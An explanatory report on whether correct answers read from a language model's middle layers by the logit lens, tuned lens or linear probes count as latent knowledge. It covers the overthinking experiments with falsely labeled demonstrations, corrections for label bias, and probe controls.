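# Tests for whether an internal representation in a language model is latent knowledge

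## Why a correct answer inside a model may not be something the model knows

Latent knowledge is something a model knows but does not include in its output. Researchers can stop a language model's computation partway through and read off a provisional answer, which is sometimes correct even when the model's final answer is wrong. The model may know the truth and output something else. Alternatively, the provisional answer may be a default that the model leans towards before it has taken the rest of the text into account, and that happens to be right. The early reading is consistent with both explanations, so researchers have proposed further tests to tell them apart.

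### Hidden states and how to read them

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Within each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "in" comes to contain information about New Orleans. A small neural network then transforms each list separately. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability.

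Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. If h is the state after one layer, the state after the next is h + F(h), where F(h) is the new layer's contribution. A middle-layer state is therefore part of the sum that makes up the final state, which gives some reason to hope that a method for reading the final state will also work on the middle-layer state.

The logit lens relies on that hope. It applies the model's own output step to a middle layer, as if computation stopped there:

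scores = U · norm(h)

Here norm rescales the hidden state, and U is the output matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The method needs no training, but middle layers may store information in a different format from the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often ranked the input token highest in more than half the layers.

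Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

scores = U · norm(A · h + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained the matrix A and the vector b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final-layer probabilities. The training used no truth labels, so if the lens gives a correct answer where the model ends up wrong, that answer cannot have come from such labels. But the training does pull the lens towards the model's final output. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the learned correction may obscure intermediate steps.

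A linear probe does learn from truth labels. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, record the model's hidden state for each one, and fit a set of weights w and a constant c:

probability that the statement is true = σ(w · h + c)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and if true and false statements separate along that direction, it is a truth direction. The probe receives only the hidden state, not the text.

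High accuracy shows that a probe can recover the property from the hidden state. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use this information, since a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing. The same limit applies to the logit lens and the tuned lens. A newer readout, the Jacobian lens, partly addresses this problem. Before the output step, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that captures that layer's average effect on the final layer.

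### A right answer halfway through

Suppose a prompt contains several short film reviews, all mislabeled, with glowing reviews marked "negative" and scathing ones "positive". The last review calls a film warm, funny and generous, and its label is blank. The model outputs "negative", following the pattern, but the logit lens gives "positive" at a middle layer. This example is modeled on an experiment by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023). Their paper, *Overthinking the Truth*, conjectures that the model "knows" the right answer but imitates its prompt and "says" the wrong one.

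Hetherington (2018), in *Knowing What Knowing Is*, retells Bertrand Russell's 1948 example of someone who is right without knowing. You walk past a wall clock that shows 9:12, and you believe that it is 9:12. You are right, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. You also have decent evidence for your belief, since clocks have been reliable for you in the past. Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, concluded that in such a case he would have a true belief about the time "but not knowledge".

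It is hard to say what the belief lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) attributes one proposal, sensitivity, to Robert Nozick. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. The passer-by's belief fails this condition because the clock would have shown 9:12 at any hour. A "positive" reading from a middle layer also fails if the lens would have given "positive" for a hostile review. The experimenter can't determine this from the one reading and has to find out what the lens would have given in other circumstances.

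No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, and some philosophers allow a "lightweight" sense of the word in which true belief is enough. For example, a teacher who wants to know how many students know the capital of Austria counts the ones who answer "Vienna". In this sense, an answer inside a model that is correct by luck might count as knowledge, but it would still have to be a belief.

### Two kinds of default answer

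A question-blind prior is an answer the model favors whatever the question, such as a frequent word or the first option in a list. A context-free answer depends on the question but not on the surrounding text. In the film example, the middle layers might favor "positive" for every review, which would be a question-blind prior. Or they might represent "warm, funny and generous" as praise regardless of the labeled examples, which would give a context-free answer. Changing one part of the prompt at a time distinguishes the two.

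| Source of the middle-layer reading | A hostile review replaces the friendly one | Surrounding text changes the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question-blind prior | Reading stays the same | Reading stays the same |
| Context-free answer | Reading changes | Reading stays the same |
| Answer based on the whole prompt | Reading changes | Reading changes |

A tendency to favor certain answers regardless of the question can also come from the readout instead of the model. Belrose and colleagues compared the logit lens's average predictions with those of the final layer in GPT-Neo-2.7B. At most layers the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits, a measure of the distance between probability distributions. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, differed by only 0.0068 bits. The lens systematically favored some tokens until the very end of the network.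 Belrose and colleagues infer that the changes in its readings from layer to layer do not show a belief being updated on new evidence. A rational agent's beliefs should not drift predictably, because anyone who could predict the drift could profit by betting against the agent.

Halawi and colleagues correct for a constant bias toward one label by comparing each label's probability with its own typical value. On a task with two labels, a reading counts as correct if the true label gets more than its median probability across the dataset. Suppose the lens gives "positive" a median probability of 0.7 across reviews, but 0.6 on a hostile one. That reading counts as "negative" because 0.6 is below the median, even though "positive" is still the more probable label. A lens that gave every review the same 0.7 would get no credit. This scoring does not filter out a context-free answer, because that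 answer varies with the review.

Whether a context-free answer counts as knowledge is debatable. The answer depends on what the review says, so it isn't right purely by chance. But if the prompt had begun by defining "negative" as the label for films the reviewer liked, the correct answer would have been "negative", and the context-free answer would still have been "positive". It was right in the original example because the surrounding text happened to be safe to ignore. It seems fair to say that the model has detected the reviewer's enthusiasm, but saying that it knows the answer to the question it was asked is a further claim.

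### Carrying information and believing

A correct answer read from a model's hidden state may also fall short of knowledge because the model doesn't believe it. People learn about the world from dictionaries and about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, yet neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses these examples to distinguish carrying information from believing it. A successful probe shows that a researcher can learn something from a hidden state, but people can also learn from tracks in the snow, so this doesn't show that the model believes anything.

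Hofweber and colleagues distinguish beliefs from other mental states by their standard of correctness, which is truth. You can imagine that you are head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake if it were false. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs in this sense. Its internal states work properly when they help predict the next token, so a false picture of the world would not be a defect if it predicted the text well. They think further training that rewards truthful answers can change this by giving the states truth as a goal.

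Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a system which only predicts text cannot know anything. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains. This does not fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a predictor might contain a true model of the world and deny only that truth is the model's purpose. The disagreement matters less to an experimenter than it might seem to, because both positions allow for internal states that track the truth, and experiments can measure tracking.

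*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes up a rival view, interpretationism, which looks for belief in behavior. It holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. On this view, a middle-layer "positive" that doesn't affect anything the model does is not a belief. The printed "negative" is not secure evidence of a belief either. Models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) emphasizes, and a change of context easily shifts what they appear to believe. Mislabeled reviews could work as such an instruction. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

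Much of the technical literature uses "knowledge" without choosing among these views, a usage that Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Defining Knowledge* as somewhat haphazard. Under one common standard, a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", even though it might name a different city if the sentence were reworded. Fierro and colleagues set out five definitions from philosophy, which can give different results for the same model. In their example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a true belief that is consistent with everything else it believes, but it does know this if the belief only has to lead to mostly correct predictions on relevant matters.

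A survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, found the broadest support for two definitions of knowledge: true belief with a justification, and true belief that arises from aiming at the truth. An answer that a model gives by default and that happens to be correct would be unlikely to meet either. When asked whether language models know things in practice, 54% of the philosophers answered no and 11% yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% answered no and 34% yes.

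### Four tests and four standards

Without a settled definition of knowledge, each test in this literature checks for something that should accompany knowledge but that a default answer might lack.

1. Reword the question or add irrelevant text, and see whether the reading stays the same.
2. Change the evidence that bears on the answer, and see whether the reading changes to match.
3. Alter the hidden state during a run, and see whether the model's later computation depends on it.
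4. Compare the reading with the model's related beliefs and with its choices, and see whether they fit together.

Herrmann and Levinstein offer the closest thing to a philosophical counterpart. They looked for standards that apply to internal states because the usual ways of measuring human belief transfer badly to language models. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by asking them to pick one and paying them a dollar if it happens, but a language model cannot be paid. Their four standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

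The accuracy criterion requires readings of a representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. In the cases discussed here, the reading is already right, so accuracy can't show whether the model knows the answer. Accuracy is also weak evidence on its own, because researchers can only check it on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

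Coherence covers the rewording test and much of the fourth. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that a reading stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. They also ask that readings follow the rules of logic and probability across combinations of sentences. Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. For example, a model's readings for "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" should add up to one, whichever is true.

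Use, meaning that the model relies on the representation, corresponds to the third test. In one of their illustrations, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. An experimenter then pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that it had been relying on the representation. But nobody has a full account of what else the model is doing, and a model trying to deceive would also make good use of true beliefs.

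The list has no separate test for uniformity, the requirement that one decoding method work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement on practical grounds. Researchers train probes on questions they can answer and want to apply them to questions they can't, which only works if the model represents truth the same way for both. A model might instead track truth with one scheme for cities and another for numbers. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth that a probe could find.

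The four standards do not include the evidence test. Herrmann and Levinstein do discuss how beliefs should change over time. The usual rule is that after learning E, an agent's new probability for a claim should equal its old probability for that claim given E. They suggest it may be reasonable to expect something similar within a single run, as a model processes new information from its prompt, but they leave the question open because methods for measuring such changes were still immature. The omission matters for the film review because a context-free "positive" could be accurate, survive rewording, agree with the model's classifications of similar reviews and feed into later layers, even if the model had used none of the text above it.

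## Default answers that look like knowledge in the middle layers

Halawi and colleagues found, across a wide range of tasks, that when a prompt is full of wrongly labeled examples, answers read from a model's middle layers are often more accurate than its final output. How much this shows about the model's knowledge depends on what else could make the middle layers more accurate.

### The overthinking experiment

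Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, using few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples (demonstrations) before the question. Eight of the models, including GPT-J, GPT2-XL, GPT-NeoX and Llama2-7B, were trained only to predict text, and the other three were also trained to follow instructions. The questions came from 14 text-classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, topic, and whether one sentence follows from another. For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts, most with up to 40 demonstrations.

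In the main condition, every demonstration was wrong in a consistent way. The experimenters moved the labels around a cycle, so in one prompt every sports article might be labeled "business" and every business article "science". With only two labels, this swaps them. GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with 40 such demonstrations than with 40 correct ones, and 15 points lower with random labels. The models learned the pattern in the false labels rather than simply being confused by them. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that fit the pattern, about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as after none.

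The researchers then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at every layer. In early layers, accuracy was about the same after correct and false demonstrations. In later layers, a gap opened sharply as accuracy rose after correct demonstrations and fell after false ones. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the point where this gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and in Pythia-6.9B it happened at layer 9.

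Computation past the critical layer made the answers worse, which Halawi and colleagues call overthinking. After false demonstrations, answers read from GPT-J's layer 16 were more accurate than its output on all but one dataset, and answers read from Llama2-7B's layer 19 were more accurate than its output on all 14. The size of the effect varies between models, as the averages for three of them show.

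| Model | Output, correct demonstrations | Output, false demonstrations | Late layers removed, false demonstrations | Only late attention removed, false demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain from removing late layers clearly exceeds the noise. Even in GPT-J, stopping early recovers little more than a third of the accuracy lost to the false demonstrations.

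Two further results are hard to explain if the model knows the answer and merely imitates its prompt. First, when Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats for film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell in only ten. Four did not show the effect, and one gave poor accuracy even with correct demonstrations. Second, stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when the demonstrations were correct and the model had nothing false to imitate. Late layers can evidently make classification less accurate for reasons other than imitation. Halawi and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the task and what the models originally learned to do.

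### The heads that copy false labels

Halawi and colleagues removed different parts of the late layers to find out where the false labels enter. Removing just the late attention heads, the components in each layer that carry out the attention step, improved GPT-J's accuracy almost as much as removing the late layers entirely. Removing just the small neural networks in those layers raised accuracy only from 37.4% to 38.0%.

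They then looked for individual heads that copy false labels, which they call false induction heads. Such a head attends to the labels in the demonstrations, picks out those that follow items of the same class as the question, and makes those labels more probable. In a toy task about sorting objects, the demonstrations gave vegetables the label "sport". When the question was "beet", one head attended to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". A score measures the first two properties:

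score = attention to labels of same-class items − (attention to labels of other items) / (number of labels − 1)

Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total. The accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations shrank by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, while accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by only about one point. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy task, so the copying is not limited to one dataset. The heads also had the third property, raising the false label's score on the toy task by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of heads, the average difference was about zero.

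This is good evidence about how false labels reach the output, but much weaker evidence that the middle layers hold the right answer. Suppose that, on a task of labelling reviews "positive" or "negative", those layers held only a constant preference for "positive". Heads that copied swapped labels would push the output's accuracy below 50%, and removing them would bring it back up towards 50%, even though the model had never computed the sentiment of any review.

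*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a follow-up using sums whose answers are all one too high, identified two more groups of heads involved in handling false demonstrations. Heads of this kind also helped with a cipher and base-8 addition, so the paper warns that zeroing them out to make a model more truthful could damage other abilities.

### Correcting for a favored label

A middle-layer reading that always gives the same answer can score well when one label is more common than the other. For example, if 70 of 100 film reviews are positive and 30 are negative, a reading that always gives "positive" is right 70 times. If the model's output is right on 42 of the positive reviews and 18 of the negative ones, it is right 60 times. The reading then appears to beat the output by ten percentage points, even though the reading contains no information about any review.

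Balanced accuracy exposes this by giving each class equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive reviews right + share of negative reviews right)

The reading scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, which is chance. The output scores ½ × (60% + 60%) = 60%, so it is more accurate than the reading.

Such preferences are common and can be large. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 favors labels that appear often in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that are common in general. When a prompt ended with a negative example, nearly 90% of the answers could be negative, even if most of the prompt's examples were positive. In a dataset with 14 equally common topics, the model chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Such a bias usually shifts all the probabilities together and leaves the information intact. With one prompt, counting a review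 as positive only when the model gave "positive" a probability above 0.68, instead of 0.5, gave 94% accuracy.

Halawi and colleagues base their median correction on this observation. With more than two labels, the threshold is higher. On a four-topic task, the true topic's probability has to fall in the top quarter of the values that topic receives across the dataset. The method assumes that all labels are equally common. In the example with 70 positive reviews, only 50 can lie above the median, so even a perfect reading would miss 20 positive reviews and score 80%. Without any correction, GPT-J's early-layer accuracies became noisier and sometimes fell to chance, but most datasets still showed overthinking.

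On balanced data the correction therefore rules out a constant preference, whether it comes from the model, the prompt or the lens.

Halawi and colleagues also considered whether the models had only learned new names for the classes. They replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", which have no connection to film reviews outside the prompt. After false demonstrations with these labels, the middle layers no longer beat chance, so their earlier success had relied on the ordinary meanings of the label words. A context-free answer would also rely on those meanings, so this result does not rule out that the middle layers had been giving one.

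### Early guesses and the lean towards "positive"

Defaults also appear in ordinary text that contains no false examples. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. The ten most frequent tokens, such as common determiners and prepositions, make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text. In Pythia-6.9B, they accounted for more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only about 33% at the last. Around 80% of those first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing and then refining. The first layer has little information about the context, so a frequent token is the best guess.

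The lens might be responsible for some of this. When a hidden state contains little information, a lens trained to match the final output does best by giving the average output, which favors frequent words. Rare tokens, not frequent ones, dominate the early readings of the logit lens, but Gupta and colleagues attribute this to that lens failing to decode early layers. To test the tuned lens, they retrained it with the influence of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common early prediction, so training on frequent words alone is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

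A first-layer guess of "the" cannot be mistaken for knowledge of a film review, so the multiple-choice results are more relevant to the puzzle. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four solved examples and a question, then tracked how highly each permitted answer ranked at each layer. The permitted answers rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the layers, and the models chose among them in the second half.

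An intervention supported this division. The experimenters took a hidden state from a run on a film review and inserted it at the same layer of a run on an exam question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late layer.

Pythia-6.9B leaned towards option A in its middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" was on average the leading label until the last layer. GPT2-XL leaned more strongly. These are averages over many questions, so the leading label may have differed between reviews. But a lean towards "positive" is enough to inflate raw accuracy when most reviews are positive.

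The finding by Gupta and colleagues casts doubt on any middle-layer accuracy reported without a correction. The experiment shares three models and a film-review task with that of Halawi and colleagues, but it does not overturn their result, because their median correction removes a constant lean toward one answer. Gupta and colleagues also did not test false demonstrations.

Readings at these layers can also be weaker than an accuracy figure suggests. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied the logit lens to models detecting fake news and found that the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. An experimenter who compares only the permitted labels may be ranking two answers that are both far below the model's top prediction.

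### Three explanations and how to separate them

A correct answer read from the middle layers could be a default that the model favors whatever the question, or an answer to the question computed without using the context. It could also come from a computation that took the false examples into account and still ranked the right answer highest. This last possibility is closest to the ordinary idea of someone who knows better. A suitable control can distinguish any two of these explanations.

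| Explanations to separate | Control | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Question-blind prior and context-free answer | Balance the labels and score each class separately | A prior scores at chance overall, while an informative context-free answer scores above it |
| Question-blind prior and weighed judgment | Keep the examples but replace the question with text that has no content | A prior keeps its preference, while a judgment about the question should lose it |
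| Context-free answer and weighed judgment | Shuffle the questions among contexts, some of which change the right answer | A context-free answer follows the question alone, while a weighed judgment also follows the context |

Zhao and colleagues introduced the content-free control, which replaces the review with "N/A". GPT-3 should have rated this 50% positive, but with one prompt it gave 61.8%. They correct for this by dividing each label's probability by the probability it gets for "N/A". If a real review is then rated 60% positive, the corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the answer switches to "negative". *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a much stronger preference, in which a template with no content in it led the model to predict "positive" with over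 90% probability.

However, text without content is hard to find. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that using "N/A" as the text without content to correct GPT-J tilted its sentiment answers towards "positive". *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that in tasks that compare two texts, using "N/A" for both makes them identical, so the model may judge that one follows from the other.

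Fei and colleagues instead used random words from the dataset and found a default between a question-blind prior and a context-free answer. When GPT-J had to label tweets as hateful or neutral, random English words produced no preference. Random words from the tweets produced "hate" with a probability of 0.95, so the dataset's vocabulary was enough to trigger the answer, even in a meaningless order. Halawi and colleagues used the same dataset and model, but their median correction should remove a bias that all the tweets share. It would not remove word associations that differ between hateful and neutral tweets, and those could produce a score above chance.

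For the last row of the table, a useful first step is to run each question without any examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) formally defines one classifier that receives only the task instructions and another that also receives demonstrations, with either correct or inverted labels. It calls the first a "zero-shot prior"; this report calls that classifier's outputs context-free answers. An experimenter could compare a middle-layer reading after false demonstrations with the model's answer without any demonstrations. If the two match on each review, including the reviews they get wrong, a context-free answer is the simpler explanation for the reading.

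Agreement would not show whether the model ignored the false examples or weighed and rejected them, because it would give the same answers either way. The design used by Halawi and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases, since their scoring never makes the correct label for a review depend on the demonstrations. Distinguishing them requires contexts that legitimately change the answer, such as a prompt that begins by redefining the labels.

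### Replications and newer models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, on which the logit lens works poorly. They show results for a dataset where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After false demonstrations, accuracy peaked in an early layer at about 40% to 45%, modestly above the chance level of about 33% for three labels, and fell to chance by the end.

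*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a much more extreme case. Liu gave models eight animal descriptions, all labeled "cat", and then a description of a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens's accuracy was almost 100% at layers 9 to 11 but had fallen to zero by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it.

A constant preference for "dog" could explain the near-perfect accuracy in the middle layers more simply than latent knowledge. Every test item in this measurement was a dog, and a reading counted as correct if "dog" was more probable than "cat", so a layer that always favored "dog" would score 100%. Liu argues that comparing the all-"cat" prompts with balanced ones controls for bias in the lens, since both use the same lens and target word. That comparison helps explain why the late layers differ between the two kinds of prompt, but a constant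 preference for "dog" would produce near-perfect accuracy in the middle layers for both, which is what Liu observed. Accuracy also fell to 49% after balanced examples, so false labels can't be the whole reason for the decline. Liu ran the reverse case, with all-"dog" labels and cats to identify, but reports only final answers for it. Lens readings for cats at layers 9 to 11 would distinguish between the two explanations.

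Liu also got a different result from removing heads. In Pythia-1B, zeroing the heads that most promoted the false label did not help, and it lowered accuracy with balanced examples. Copying the attention output of three layers from a run with balanced examples did help, raising the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the balanced run's 0.443. But the copied states contain information from better examples, so the recovery doesn't show that the right answer was already present.

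On the same model, the "N/A" correction raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on the animal task, but did not raise it on a negation task. Label bias can therefore explain all, some or none of a failure, depending on the task.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose tasks that a model can't answer reliably without context. In one, the model has to infer from examples which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. Without examples, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models could only guess. One false example among several correct ones lowered accuracy by 16 points on average.

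The logit lens gave almost no probability to either operation until the late layers, where the two rose together, ending at 0.39 for the correct operation and 0.22 for the false one. At no layer did it show a right answer that was later replaced by a wrong one. This is expected if the early right answers in the original experiment were context-free, since this task had no context-free answer. The comparison is only suggestive, because Jiao and colleagues used one false example, while Halawi and colleagues made all of them false.

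False examples still sway much larger models. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,500 problems whose demonstrations follow a false scientific rule. The prompts hint that the rule is, for example, someone's personal theory, and the model should answer according to real science. Counting only answers that followed one of the two rules, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the real one 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. Removing the demonstrations raised this rate by an average of 30 percentage points in Qwen3 models, so these models could often answer correctly when no examples misled them.

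Li and colleagues report only answers for the commercial models, so their results don't show what those models' middle layers contained. In Qwen3-4B, they found neurons, mostly in layers 33 to 35, that the demonstrations activated and that favored the false answer. However, they searched only from layer 24 onwards, and resetting the 50 strongest of these neurons to the values they had without demonstrations had only a small effect.

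### Whether the middle layers resist the false examples

A middle layer may give the right answer after 40 false examples because the misleading information has not yet reached it in a usable form, rather than because it resists the examples. Halawi and colleagues suggest this in their explanation of the critical layer. They hypothesize that the model represents whether a demonstration is correct only after that layer, and that late heads then attend to those representations.

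Other measurements suggest that some of it arrives earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) estimated where context influences GPT-2's processing of sentiment. The last four of the 12 layers accounted for 46% of the effect, the middle four for 39% and the first four for 15%. In Liu's experiment, readings after all-"cat" and balanced examples already differed at layer 3. Jiao and colleagues trained probes that detected both the correct and the false rule in early-to-middle layers, although a probe can learn to compute an answer that the model never computes.

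A layer can contain information about the false labels that has not been combined with the question. The information could also have been combined with the question but been outweighed by stronger evidence, and only then would "resist" be the right word. Equal accuracy after correct and false demonstrations does not distinguish these cases, partly because accuracy is a coarse measure. Suppose that at some layer the probability of "positive" is 0.9 for friendly reviews and 0.1 for hostile ones after correct demonstrations, but 0.6 and 0.4 after false ones. With equal numbers of each kind of review, the midpoint stays at 0.5, every review remains on the correct side of it, and accuracy is 100% both times. Yet the false demonstrations have removed most of the difference between the two kinds. Such a layer would be a better candidate for resistance than one whose probabilities had not moved.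 Even then, the right answer might be there only because the model uses it to produce the wrong one, since following a swapped-label pattern requires working out which reviews are friendly.

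## Whether the knowledge is in the model or in the probe

Unlike the logit lens, a trained probe learns from truth labels, so its accuracy may come from those labels rather than from anything the model represents about truth.

### How a probe can supply the answer itself

The simplest way for a probe to label statements correctly without using the model's knowledge is to memorize the labels. A hidden state usually encodes which words the model has just read, so a flexible probe can store a label for each word or statement and look it up. A probe can also fit a feature that only correlates with truth. If most of the true statements in the training set are about famous cities and most of the false ones are about obscure villages, a direction that tracks fame will separate most of them. Finally, the probe can compute the answer itself. The hidden state for "37 + 45 = 82" may contain the three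 numbers even if the model hasn't computed the sum, and a large enough probe could learn to add.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, state the general problem: if a hidden state keeps all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. They also devised the standard control for memorization. Their probes identified parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave every word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing about English explains these labels, so a probe has to memorize them. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

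selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could learn almost any labeling. Cutting it to 10 hidden units barely changed its accuracy on the real task and raised its selectivity to 16.6 points.

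Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points vs. 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to identify from it.

Two papers criticize the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the states as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because it gives a word the same label everywhere, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt that the model represents the property, but it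 does not prove that the model lacks it.

Researchers can also shuffle labels to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate hidden states associated with success on a question from those associated with failure. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but made the label for any one question random. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success state higher than a randomly chosen failure state, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

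Random labels do not detect a probe that computes the answer itself. A probe that had learned to add would fail on random labels, because they follow no rule, so it would appear highly selective even if the model had never added anything. Other controls can detect such a probe, although there is no fixed limit on how much computation a probe may do.

| Control | What it helps exclude | What it leaves open |
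|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Memorized labels | Features that accompany truth, and answers the probe computes |
| A linear or very small probe | Elaborate computation by the probe | Simple features that accompany truth |
| Hidden states from an untrained model | Answers available from the input words alone | Features other than truth that the model learned in training |
| New subjects | Features that accompany truth only in the training subjects | Features that accompany truth in both sets |

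The value of testing a probe on new subjects depends on which subjects are chosen. A probe that tracks fame rather than truth may do well on both cities and authors, and a probe that does well on new subjects may still fail on negated sentences. The most informative test cases are those where a probe for truth and a probe for the suspected feature would give different results.

### Right answers that a model never gives

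Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much better a probe can rank answers than the model's own outputs can. For each question, they form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and define knowledge as the share of pairs ranked correctly:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K depends on how one scores the answers. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin large enough to exclude chance.

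The study used three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. By probability of generation, Gemma-2-9B ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. When asked to judge each answer, it ranked five correctly, but it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.98. The probe ranked all eight correctly, but it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080.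 Perfect knowledge in this sense requires only that the right answers rank above the wrong ones, so the probe met that standard even though it rated every answer as probably wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues ran about 1,700 such questions on each of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, asking about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the right one if it was missing, and had another language model grade them. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

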